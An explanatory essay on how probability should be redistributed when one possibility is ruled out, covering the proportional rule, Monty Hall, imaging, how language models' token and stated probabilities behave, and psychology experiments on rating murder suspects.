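# How language models redistribute probability when a possibility is ruled out

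## Ruling out a possibility and sharing out its probability

When one of several competing answers is ruled out, its probability has to be shared among the others. A doctor does this when a test rules out a disease. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to do it now that people ask them for diagnoses and forecasts. Probability theory provides a standard method, and researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the ones that method gives.

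Suppose a painting has gone missing and the police are sure that exactly one of three suspects took it. They give A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. Then an alibi clears A completely. How likely is it now that B did it?

The three suspects form a *partition*, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Clearing A is an *elimination*: it excludes one possibility in the partition, so that its probability becomes zero. What the police now need is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another holds. By definition, the probability of B given not-A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of not-A. But if B is the thief then A is not, so "B and not-A" comes to the same thing as plain B, and the formula shrinks to

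P(B given not-A) = P(B) / (1 − P(A)).

The *proportional rule* is to divide each remaining probability by the total that remains. B's probability becomes 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%, and C's becomes 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the procedure into three steps: to set the probability of the excluded possibility to zero, to multiply the other probabilities by a common factor (here, two) so that they add up to one, and to recalculate the probability of any broader claim, such as "B or C", by adding up the probabilities of the possibilities it covers. The use of a common factor needs justification. The alibi is just as true if B is guilty as if C is, so by itself it cannot favour either of them. B was one and a half times as likely as C before the alibi, and that ratio should stay the same. This argument assumes that the news about A bears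 equally on B and C, which is sometimes false.

Forensic scientists apply the same arithmetic to much longer lists of suspects. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) considers a crime on an island where about 1% of people have the DNA profile found at the scene. With 100 islanders and no other evidence, a suspect who matches has a probability of 0.5025 of being the source. If the police then test one more islander and find no match, that person's probability of about 0.005 is shared among the remaining islanders, and the suspect's probability rises to 0.5051.

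There are some easy ways to get the transfer wrong:

| What happens to A's 50 points | B | C | Total | B divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 60% | 40% | 100% | 1.5 |
| No change | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Equal split | 55% | 45% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Everything to the favourite | 80% | 20% | 100% | 4 |

Leaving B and C unchanged is an easy mistake for anyone who considers each suspect separately, since the alibi was about A. The probabilities then total only 50%, although somebody took the painting. Adding 25 points to each remaining suspect makes C, the weaker suspect, too likely relative to B, though an equal split sounds fair. Giving all 50 points to B, the second most likely suspect before the alibi, makes B too likely relative to C. These last two mistakes still produce a total of 100%, so nobody can detect them without knowing the probabilities from before the alibi.

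An equal split is also hard to detect in this example, because its result is only five points from the proportional one. It would be easier to detect with starting probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 percent. If the 50 percent possibility is ruled out, the proportional rule gives 90 and 10, while an equal split gives 70 and 30. But these figures make it harder to detect when the remaining favourite receives all the freed probability, since that gives 95 and 5, so a careful tester would use several sets of starting probabilities.

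### Reading probabilities off a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) distinguishes three ways to get a confidence figure for a model's answer. A researcher can read off the *token probability*, the probability the model assigns to a possible next token, such as "B" after "The thief is suspect". The researcher can also ask the model how likely it is that B did it and take the number it writes, its *stated probability*. Or the researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. If the answer is a single token and the sampling settings don't change the probabilities, these frequencies only estimate the token probabilities. If the model writes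 out some reasoning before it answers, the two can differ.

Stated and token probabilities can differ widely. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same split as in the suspects example. The model gave the first option 98% of the time. Yet when they asked it to write down the probabilities for five other distributions, it came within five percentage points on every one. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same gap in the token probabilities of a much smaller model. For a coin that the prompt described as landing heads 0.5% of the time, the model put 67.8% on "heads".

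The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-2, across its training stages. Its average distance from the requested distribution grew at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

These experiments don't establish that token probabilities reflect a model's beliefs better than its stated probabilities do. The model was told to behave like a die, and an assistant that has learned to give its best answer will be bad at that whatever it believes. Similarly, a detective who must name one thief will name the most likely suspect, whether that suspect's probability is 50% or 99%. This affects how to interpret eliminations. If a model's token probabilities put 98% on A before A's alibi and 98% on B after it, B seems to have received nearly all of A's probability, but the same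 model might write "60% and 40%" if asked.

Jang and colleagues ran a test that comes close to ruling out a possibility. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it never did, and it chose 37 in 52% of calls. This is far from an even spread over the remaining 99 numbers, which was their standard for comparison. The result could still fit the proportional rule if 37 had a probability of about 12% beforehand.

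A model can choose the right probability in a multiple-choice question and still not follow it when completing a sentence. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics from which a hospital worker had about a 15% chance of burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. The model picked the correct figure for anxiety from a list with near certainty. But when it had to complete a sentence naming the likeliest condition, it put 99% on anxiety, even though burnout was likelier. Labels also affect the probabilities, which is a problem when suspects are called A, B and C. When a prompt offered two options and described them as equally likely, the ten models in the study gave "A" between 72% and 99%.

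The last step of a language model's computation makes the next-token probabilities add up to one, so the no-change error can't appear in them as a missing half. A researcher who keeps only the figures for B and C and rescales them to total one has also applied the proportional rule to the model's output, turning 30% and 20% into 60% and 40%. This kind of rescaling is common. Mondal and colleagues use it to set aside stray continuations, which is reasonable for their purpose. To catch the no-change error, a tester needs to ask about B and C in separate questions, because those answers don't have to add up to one.

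Neither kind of reading is stable by itself. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured the token probability of each answer after different lead-in texts. The same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a best guess and its probability. One likely reason is that a bare question leaves room for many other openings, such as a full sentence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that different strings of tokens can also express the same meaning, so researchers usually group sampled answers by meaning before counting them.

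The probabilities a model states vary with the format of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a decision to answer or pass, and found almost no correlation between the number and the other two. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. In the third format, a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering had a positive expected score only if the model was more than two-thirds sure. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed at least 90% confidence. Larger models may be more consistent, but a test of redistribution compares probabilities from before and after a possibility is ruled out, so it should ask for both in the same format.

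### Information, suppositions and changed weights

A possibility can be ruled out for a model in three ways. The most familiar is through the prompt, as when a user writes that A has an alibi. Mondal and colleagues did this with dice, adding remarks such as that the result was not 1. Only the text before the answer changes, and the model stays the same. The model may also treat the text as unreliable. If the alibi looks weak and A keeps a 10% probability, B and C should divide the other 90% in their old 3:2 ratio, which gives them 54% and 36%.

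The second way is to ask the model to suppose that a possibility is false, as in "If A did not do it, how likely is it that B did?" Since nobody has told the model that A is innocent, its probabilities for A, B and C still apply, and the tester can compare them with its answer to the conditional question. For a future event, this is often the only way, because nothing has happened yet to rule anything out.

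Finally, someone can change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine every output. Knowledge editing usually does this to make a model complete a given prompt with a new answer in place of an old one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats such editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how to fit new information into what one already thinks. A typical edit specifies the new answer, and it is harder to judge an edit that only rules out the old one. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, Hase and colleagues see several places the prime minister might live instead and little reason to prefer any of them.

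The proportional rule still gives a result, by scaling up the probabilities the model had given the alternatives, but those may have been very small. Clearing a suspect at 50% doubles the other suspects' probabilities. Ruling out an answer that the model held at 99.9% multiplies the others by a thousand, along with any noise in them. Two alternatives at 0.06% and 0.04% then become 60% and 40%, even though the original difference between them was too small to trust.

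When an editor changes a model's weights, the choice of how to read the model's confidence also affects what the edit alters. Hase and colleagues imagine a model that is 80% confident about the title of Beyoncé's latest album. The model could assign the title a token probability of 80%, or it could always write the title and add that it is 80% sure. An edit that raises the token probability to 95% may leave the stated confidence at 80%.

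### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A set of probabilities has *coherence* if it agrees with the axioms of probability: none is negative, those in a partition add up to one, and the probability of "B or C" is the sum of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who puts 0.75 on a claim and 0.30 on its negation, and who would lose money for certain by betting at those prices. Conditional probabilities can be incoherent as well. A *forecaster*, meaning here a language model, alone or with tools, that gives probabilities for future events, might put A at 50%, B at 30%, and B at 55% on the assumption that A is out. Each figure looks harmless, but together they contradict the definition of conditional probability. (Philosophers dispute exactly what coherence requires of conditional probabilities; the ratio used above is the usual standard.)

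Anyone can check whether forecasts are coherent before the truth is known, but their accuracy, meaning how close they are to what actually happened, can be measured only afterwards. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. Suppose A has been ruled out, and one detective puts B at 60% and C at 40%, while another puts B at 90% and C at 20%. The second pair is incoherent because it adds up to 110%, but if B is the thief, it scores 0.025, far better than the coherent pair's 0.16.

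So incoherent figures can score better than coherent ones. Still, for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. For example, taking five points off each of the second detective's numbers gives 85% and 15%, which score slightly better than 90% and 20% whether the thief is B or C. But knowing this doesn't reveal which coherent sets are close to the truth. A detective who puts B at 1% and C at 99% is coherent, but very inaccurate if B did it.

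*Calibration* is measured over many forecasts. Of the things a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose there are 100 cases with two suspects each, and the first suspect is guilty in 50 cases and the second in the other 50. A forecaster always gives the first suspect 50%. It gives the second suspect 70% in half the cases, and 35 of those 50 suspects are guilty. It gives the second suspect 30% in the other half, and 15 of those 50 are guilty. Every figure is calibrated, but the two probabilities in each case add up to 120% or 80% instead of 100%.

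Calibration also does not guarantee accuracy. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar in their Qwen models. On 842 questions, they compared the models' stated confidence, after adjustment, with agreement among repeated samples. Adjusted confidence had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It clustered near the models' overall success rate of 28%, and in nine of the ten groups of questions it never rose above 50%, even for correct answers.

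## When keeping the old proportions is correct

B and C kept their old ratio of 3:2 because A's alibi is equally true whichever of them took the painting. This reasoning depends on four assumptions: the list of suspects is complete, the police learn only that A is innocent, this news is as likely to reach them if B is the thief as if C is, and they actually learn it rather than imagine what would follow if it were true. A careless test of a language model can violate any of these assumptions without the tester noticing.

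### Someone who isn't on the list

Suppose the police allow a 10% chance that the thief is somebody they have never heard of, and divide the other 90% among the three named suspects, with 45% for A, 27% for B and 18% for C. When A is ruled out, 55 points remain, and the proportional rule gives B 49%, C 33% and the stranger 18%. The ratio of B to C is still 3:2, but B is eleven points below the 60% it had with the shorter list. The gap widens with every elimination. If B is ruled out too, C's probability is 100% with the list of three names, but 64% with the longer list, which leaves 36% for the stranger.

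The formula P(B) / (1 − P(A)) uses only the forecasts for A and B, so it gives 27/55, or 49%, whether or not the stranger is listed. A tester who instead rescales the figures for B and C to total one gets 60% and 40%, which treats the stranger's probability as zero.

Overlap between the possibilities is a more serious problem, because it makes the formula itself wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that thief A acted alone, 10% that A and B acted together, 20% that B acted alone and 30% that C did. A is involved with probability 50% and B with probability 30%, the same two figures as before, so the formula again gives 60% for B. But if A was not involved, only "B alone" and "C alone" remain, at 20% and 30%, so the correct probability for B is 20/50, or 40%.

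### Learning that A is out, and nothing else

The next condition is that someone who learns a fact learns nothing else relevant. The philosopher David Lewis discussed it in a 1986 postscript to his paper *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. Normally the condition holds, and the conditional probability is the right one to end up with. Lewis's exception was the remark "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." A KGB able to install a president could presumably control the news as well, so if Reagan did work for the KGB, Lewis would very likely never find out. Yet if Lewis did learn it, he would believe it. The conditional probability was correct, but Lewis couldn't learn the fact about Reagan without also learning that he had found out.

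Suppose that polls in a party leadership contest put A on 40% of the vote, B on 35% and C on 25%, and a forecaster gives them a 50%, 40% and 10% chance of winning. If the forecaster learns only that A does not win, B's chance rises to 80% and C's to 20%. Now suppose instead that A withdraws a week before the vote, and that A and C have similar politics. If three quarters of A's supporters move to C and the rest to B, C leads by 55% to 45% and becomes the favourite, so 80% is far too high for B.

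A coherent forecaster can hold both views. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A withdraws and a 45% chance that A stays in and loses. B wins 40% of the time if A withdraws and about 84% of the time if A stays in and loses. Withdrawal is much the rarer case, so B's overall chance when A doesn't win is about 80%. A tester who asks for B's chance if A withdraws, and compares the answer with 80%, will therefore mark a good forecaster wrong.

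Logicians have names for this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* uses "revision" only for new information about the world as it was, and "updating" for news that the world has changed. In its example, a table holds either a book or a magazine but not both. Learning that there is a book on the table rules out the magazine, but learning that someone has since put a book there does not. One remedy, also useful when writing forecasting questions, is to attach a time to every claim.

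### How the news arrived

Even when news is true and complete, how someone learned it can carry information. The Monty Hall puzzle is the famous example. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) traces it to Selvin, who posed it, and to Marilyn vos Savant, who popularized it in a *Parade* magazine column. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. The proportional rule gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, so there seems to be no reason to switch.

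Suppose a contestant picks door 1 in 300 games, and the car is behind each door in 100 of them. The host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that hides a goat, and tosses a coin if both would do. When the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 in about 50 games. When it is behind door 2, the host must open door 3 in all 100. When it is behind door 3, the host never opens that door. So the host opens door 3 in about 150 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 100 of them, which means switching wins two times out of three.

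Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* discusses a similar puzzle in which the mistake is easier to see. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and only the jailer knows which. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed. Whichever one the jailer names, the proportional rule lowers prisoner a's chance of execution from two thirds to a half. That can't be right, because prisoner a already knew the jailer would name b or c, and so could have lowered the estimate without asking.

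Their diagnosis, which follows earlier writers, is that the list of possibilities is too short. Each entry should combine a fact with a report, such as "a will live, and the jailer says b". Conditioning on the longer list gives the right answer. The short list gives the same answer only if the report was equally likely in every possibility that survives it, a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*. For the missing painting, it comes down to one line:

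new ratio of B to C = old ratio × P(report if B did it) / P(report if C did it).

An ordinary alibi check on A gives the same result whether B or C is guilty, so the last fraction is one and the ratio of B's probability to C's does not change.

Now suppose the news comes from an informant who knows the thief, agrees to name one innocent suspect, and will never name C. In 100 such cases, A is the thief in 50, and the informant has to name B. B is the thief in 30, and the informant has to name A. C is the thief in 20, and the informant can name either; if a coin decides, the informant names A in ten. The police therefore hear "A is innocent" in 40 cases, and B is the thief in 30 of them. That puts B at 75% and C at 25%, rather than 60% and 40%. The informant's true statement rules out A just as the alibi would, but the informant was certain to name A if B was the thief and only 50% likely to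 if C was.

The result depends on the coin flip. If the informant always names A when C is guilty, the probabilities return to 60% for B and 40% for C. If the informant always names B when C is guilty, hearing A named proves that B did it. Police who know nothing of the informant's habits can only place B's probability of guilt somewhere between 60% and 100%. This problem is common, and Grünwald and Halpern stress that the probabilities on the longer list are often unclear. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for such cases.

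The police also can't tell from the informant's record whether the condition holds. Over many cases, the informant clears A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The police would see the same record if C were never guilty, B were guilty in 40% of cases and A in 60%, and the proportional rule would then work perfectly. Grünwald and Halpern cite a general theorem that reports alone are not enough to determine whether the condition holds. The police would have to know who turned out to be guilty, or how the informant chooses whom to clear.

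Grünwald and Halpern prove that the proportional rule is guaranteed to be right, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap. "A is innocent" and "B is innocent" overlap because both are true when C did it, whereas "it was A" and "it was not A" can't both be true. So if the police decide in advance to check A, and would announce either result, they can safely divide each remaining probability by the remaining total. With the informant, no way of choosing whom to clear would make the rule right for both names. For example, if the informant always clears A when C is guilty, the rule is correct on hearing that A is innocent. But that informant clears B only when A is the thief, so on hearing that B is innocent, A's probability should be 100%, and the rule would put it at 71%.

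A language model's situation is usually closer to the informant's case than to the planned check, because when a user writes "it isn't A", the model often has too little information to determine why the user mentioned A rather than somebody else.

### Learning and imagining

People also ask what would follow if A were innocent, even when they have no evidence of it or are sure that A is guilty. In 1976, Lewis proposed a different way to move probability for such questions, called *imaging*. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) describes it using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Imaging moves each excluded world's probability to the remaining world most like it, whereas conditioning follows the proportional rule. In Lewis's example, three worlds have a probability of one third each, and the third world, which is most like the second, is ruled out. Conditioning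 then gives the first two worlds a half each, while imaging gives the first one third and the second two thirds.

Suppose A and C are night guards at the museum and B is a dealer from another city. A world in which A let himself in and took the painting is closer to one in which C did it than to one in which B did. Imaging then moves all of A's 50 points to C, leaving B at 30% and C at 70%.

Lewis thought that imaging and conditioning both make the smallest possible change, in different senses. Imaging moves probability no further than it has to, while conditioning keeps the ratios between the remaining possibilities. General imaging, a later version of imaging, lets equally close worlds share the probability. If the B and C worlds are equally close to A's and share evenly, each gains 25 points, which gives B 55% and C 45%. If B's world is the closest, B gets all of A's probability and ends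 on 80%. Either the equal split or the transfer to the favourite could be correct when the question is about what would have happened, though both look like plain mistakes when it is about evidence.

The equal split has defenders as a response to evidence. Eva and Hartmann describe a rule that Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived in 2010 from the aim of keeping Brier scores low. When the evidence is certain, the rule adds the same amount to every surviving world. Critics object that this changes the ratios between those worlds. The result also depends on how finely someone divides up the worlds. If B could have escaped by van or by train, three worlds survive instead of two. Each gains about 17 points, so B ends up with 63% instead of 55%, although nobody has learned anything new about B. The proportional rule gives B 60% however many escape routes the police think of, which seems a strong reason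 to prefer it.

*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) ties conditioning and imaging to cause and effect. Conditioning treats a supposition as something observed, while imaging treats it as something brought about from outside. For example, Alice, an office worker, thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a fire in the building. If she supposes that the fire alarm is ringing, as if she had just learned it, the probability of a fire rises to 3.2% and that of an evacuation to 98%. If she supposes that the alarm were ringing because of some fault, the probability of an evacuation still rises to 98%, but that of a fire stays at 0.5%. Eva, Shear and Fitelson similarly pair conditioning with revision and imaging with updating. A candidate's withdrawal is also more like a change from outside than an observation.

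Small differences in wording decide which method applies. The answer to "If A did not take the painting, who did?" must be B or C. The answer to "If A had not taken the painting, who would have?" may well be "nobody", since the painting could still be on the wall, a possibility that wasn't on the list. For the first kind of sentence, Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, called it "well established" that people's willingness to assert "if p, then q" follows the probability of q given p. The plain "if A did not" wording is therefore better for testing the proportional rule. A model may still confuse the two kinds of sentence, as people perhaps do, since Eva and Hartmann mention experiments in which general imaging described people's changes of mind better than its rivals.

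Imaging also requires a ranking of worlds by similarity, which often nobody has. Hase and colleagues count this among the basic problems of revising what a model holds to be true. "It is not the case that X" leaves many worlds possible without singling one out, as with the prime minister's unknown new address. Some positive statements do the same. If a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and it is unclear what probability a model should then give to Obama's being American. Lewis's theory of similarity settles some of these cases satisfactorily but leaves others open. Hase and colleagues say that, as a result, it can be nearly impossible to write the answer key for a test.

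Conditioning doesn't require ranking the alternatives by similarity, but for settled facts the probabilities it scales up are tiny and unreliable. Both problems shrink when the answer was in real doubt. If a forecaster gave three outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and one is ruled out, those probabilities already rank the two that remain, without a theory of similarity.

### Do these standards apply to language models?

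In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish things that fall short of the standards of rationality from things to which those standards don't apply. A toaster is in the second group, so we don't fault it for having no coherent beliefs. The paper argues that some language models are in that group too.

Their argument starts from what a belief is for. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike an act of imagination, such as imagining oneself to be the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text serve to predict that text. People contradict themselves in what they write, so a model that copies the text well may give both a claim and its negation a probability above 50%. Such a model may contain a picture of the world, but only as an aid to prediction, so a false picture that predicted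 the text better would serve that purpose better.

Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, then truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states can then count as beliefs. The accuracy argument for coherence would then apply too. They suggest the same might hold for models connected to the world through a camera, or trained on text that someone selected for its truth. They acknowledge a weakness, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true, whether or not it is. Raters also reward brevity and helpfulness, and it is hard to say how much truthfulness must matter before the standard applies.

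Testing for this kind of coherence requires a measure of how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", counting equivalents such as "sure" and "never". This suits an elimination because the tester asks about each suspect separately. But it captures only what a model reveals, so it won't work on a model that can lie.

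They are more cautious about change over time. They think the demand to update on new evidence doesn't yet apply to language models, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for one. An edit to a model's weights is something that happens to the model, and they require only that the resulting probabilities be coherent with one another. If an edit removes A and leaves B at 90% and C at 10%, the new probabilities meet that requirement even though the old 3:2 ratio is gone. A conditional question is more demanding, because the answer has to be coherent with the model's separate forecasts for A and B. For text in a prompt, their caution seems excessive, since they accept that people get evidence by learning from others, and a message that reports an alibi looks a lot like testimony.

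Another doubt is that a language model may simulate many speakers, an idea that Hase and colleagues trace to Andreas (2022) and treat as an open question. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may have no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever speaker it is imitating at the moment. If it imitates a cautious detective before the elimination and a crime novelist after it, its two answers can conflict even though each speaker is coherent.

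A model that averages several speakers can also break the proportional rule, even if each speaker follows it exactly. Suppose one speaker puts A, B and C at 80, 15 and 5 percent, another puts them at 20, 20 and 60, and the model always gives the average. Before A is ruled out, the model gives 50, 17.5 and 32.5 percent, so the proportional rule would raise B to 35 percent. Afterward, the first speaker puts B at 75 percent and the second at 25, so the model gives 50 percent, fifteen points more than the rule does. To get 35 percent, the model would have had to give the second speaker more weight after the elimination, because that speaker had considered A's innocence four times as likely as the first had.

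Training for truthfulness probably pushes a model towards a single view of the world, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how far. This makes a failed test hard to interpret, because the model may be bad at keeping its answers consistent or may be accurately reproducing inconsistencies in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling these apart will probably require models trained from scratch on artificial text whose consistency researchers control. Hase and colleagues trained one such model for their editing experiment. The dispute matters little to someone who relies on a model's forecasts, because contradictory probabilities lead to bad decisions whether or not the model is at fault. Some researchers hold that a model is more like a database than a thinker. If so, Hase and colleagues say, its developers are responsible for its consistency.

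### What a fair test needs

A tester should begin with the model's own probabilities, or state the starting figures in the prompt, because reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same information. Starting figures like 50, 30 and 20 are better than 99.9 and a few tiny ones. The list of suspects should include "someone else", and the prompt should make clear that the thief acted alone.

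The news that a possibility is ruled out should come from a check that somebody planned in advance and would have reported whatever the result. For instance, the prompt could describe police who examined the suspects' phone records in alphabetical order, starting with A, and found that A's records rule A out completely. For a future event, the tester should use the plain indicative, "if A does not win", and ask about A withdrawing in a separate question with its own answer key.

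The questions before and after the elimination should share the same opening text, so that the model is less likely to answer them as different speakers. The tester should also ask them in separate conversations, because a model with its first answers in context may simply calculate the later ones by division. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the tester has to ask each question several times and look for a gap larger than that variation.

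A model could score perfectly on such a test by dividing by the remaining probability whenever it reads that someone is innocent. To check for this, the tester can run the same suspects twice, once with the phone records and once with the informant who never mentions C and tosses a coin when there is a choice. The right answer for B is 60% with the phone records and 75% with the informant.

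## Whether competing answers share one pool of probability

The proportional rule assumes that the probabilities of A, B and C add up to a fixed total, so B and C must gain whatever A loses. People often rate suspects as if there were no such total. In 1985 the psychologists Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie gave people murder mysteries and asked them after every clue how likely each suspect was to be the killer. People tended to change their rating of the suspect the clue was about and leave the rest alone. Even when a clue cleared a suspect, they often left the other ratings unchanged, which is the no-change error from the painting case.

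Perhaps these people simply didn't know that the ratings should total 100%. Van Wallendael and Hastie (1990), in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes*, tested a more interesting explanation, which is that people don't think of suspects as sharing anything. (Van Wallendael is the Robinson of the earlier study.)

### Three models of a list of suspects

One study compared three models of how someone might keep track of suspects. In the Bayesian model, the suspects' probabilities add up to 100%, so clearing A raises those of B and C in proportion to their previous values. In the independent model, the person tallies the evidence for and against each suspect separately, so clearing A doesn't affect the others. In the third model, based on Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence, the person can believe that the culprit is in a group of suspects without dividing that belief among its members.

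Suppose a detective has three suspects and puts 20% of their belief on A, 10% on B and 10% on C. A witness saw somebody tall, which fits A and B, so the detective puts another 30% on "A or B". The remaining 30% goes on "one of the three". When an alibi rules out A, the 30% on "A or B" moves to B, which rises to 40%. The belief on A and on "one of the three" moves to "B or C", so C stays at 10%. Without the witness, the detective would have put 60% on "one of the three" and nothing on "A or B". Ruling out A would then have moved belief only to "B or C", and B would also have stayed at 10%.

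Ratings that don't move therefore fit both Shafer's model and the independent one. To tell the models apart, Van Wallendael and Hastie counted how many clues people asked for. They assumed that people name a culprit once one suspect's rating passes a threshold, and that clearing a suspect brings people closer to that threshold only if they treat the suspects as connected.

| Model | Ratings of B and C after A's alibi | Further clues needed |
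|---|---|---|
| Bayesian pool | Rise in proportion | Fewer |
| Shafer's belief in sets | May not move, especially early on | Fewer, above all after a late alibi |
| Independent ratings | Don't move | As many as before |

In the first experiment, 40 students read about a banker's murder with three or four suspects. They knew that exactly one suspect was guilty, and the computer showed all their ratings side by side and let them change any of them. Half of the students then saw a news flash that gave one suspect an airtight alibi. After that, everyone picked clues from a grid until they felt reasonably certain. Students who had seen the alibi asked for an average of 2.4 clues about each remaining suspect, and the others asked for 2.0. The difference could easily be chance, and a shared pool of probability would predict fewer clues after the alibi.

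Students changed at least one rating after 189 of the ordinary clues. In 35% of these cases, they changed only the rating of the suspect the clue was about. In another 13%, they raised several ratings or lowered several, with no movement the other way. So in nearly half of the revisions, no rating rose as another fell. In the other 52%, at least one rating rose and at least one fell, but the amounts rarely matched the proportional rule. These counts exclude reactions to the alibi itself, which the 1985 study had covered.

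Students' ratings came closer to sharing one pool when only two suspects remained. If the pool were perfectly shared, the change in one suspect's rating would have a correlation of −1 with the total change in the others'. The correlation was −0.42 when the alibi had cut three suspects to two, −0.19 when it had cut four to three, and −0.06 when all three suspects remained. Each group had only about ten students, but earlier studies had found the same exception. With two suspects, evidence against one can only point to the other, so people may raise one rating as they lower the other without thinking of a pool.

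The second experiment varied when the alibi arrived. 120 students judged five suspects in each of two mysteries, and the alibi came after five, ten or fifteen clues. Most students had named a culprit before the fifteenth clue, so that condition was useless. The early and late groups asked for 13.2 and 12.4 clues. This was again no clear difference, although Shafer's model predicts that a late alibi should help more. The ratings failed to trade off in 47% of revisions, and that share fell as clues accumulated. Shafer's model explains this decline better than the independent model does, because in Shafer's model more evidence means more belief in small groups such as "A or B". Van Wallendael and Hastie can explain the decline with independent ratings only by supposing that people switch methods once few suspects remain.

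The researchers had doubts about their own measure because students might have noticed that the alibi made the case easier and used the advantage to be surer of their answer instead of stopping sooner. The second experiment gives this some support: 70% of students with an early alibi named the right culprit, against 57% with a late one and 26% with none. Luck can't explain the gap, since removing one innocent suspect raises the chance of a correct guess only from 20% to 25%. The independent model also predicts no effect, and failing to find an effect is weak support for any theory.

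A third experiment, with another 120 students, removed the threshold by giving everyone exactly fifteen clues. Some clues now pointed to two suspects at once, to encourage students to think about suspects in groups. Students still made about four revisions each that didn't trade off, whether none, a fifth or two fifths of the available clues pointed to two suspects.

Van Wallendael and Hastie mention what may be the best evidence against a shared pool while defending their threshold. Students quite often accused a suspect they had rated at 90% while rating another at 80% or 85%, which adds up to far more than 100%. Van Wallendael and Hastie point out that this isn't always foolish, because real problems rarely come with a complete list of possibilities, and without one, raising one rating needn't lower the others.

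### Forcing the ratings to add up

Zhao and Osherson (2014), in *Category-based updating*, tested how people redistribute probability when their answers must share a single total. They flashed 100 coloured shapes, drawn from a set of eight, at 41 students and asked how likely each of the eight was to be the next one drawn. Then they said that one particular shape was not the one drawn and asked again. The computer accepted only answers that added up to 100%, so the students had to reassign the freed probability.

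When a possibility was ruled out, its probability often went to similar ones. Zhao and Osherson illustrate this with Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple, who thinks she saw a man commit a crime. She gives four male suspects a total of 70% and four women 30%. When David, at 18%, turns out to have an alibi, she still believes the killer was a man, so she divides his share among the other three men. Albert rises from 17% to 23%, and the women's probabilities don't change. The proportional rule would put Albert at 21% and raise the women's total to about 37%.

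Many of the students reasoned like Miss Marple. When the excluded shape belonged to the more probable group (the blue shapes, say), the students' new figures were closer to hers than to the proportional rule in 91 of 131 trials. In 57 of those trials, they kept the group's total exactly the same. When the excluded shape belonged to the less probable group, the proportional rule fitted better in 78 of 124 trials.

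If David's alibi came from an ordinary check, Miss Marple is wrong to keep the men's total at 70%. If Bruce and Charles were cleared as well, she would put Albert at 70%, although he began barely more than twice as likely as any one of the four women. The proportional rule gives him 36%. But if an informant had promised in advance to clear one innocent man, chosen at random from the innocent men, and then named David, the men's total would stay at almost exactly 70%. Similarly, a student who suspected that the experimenter always excluded one of the common shapes could have had a good reason to leave the common shapes' total unchanged.

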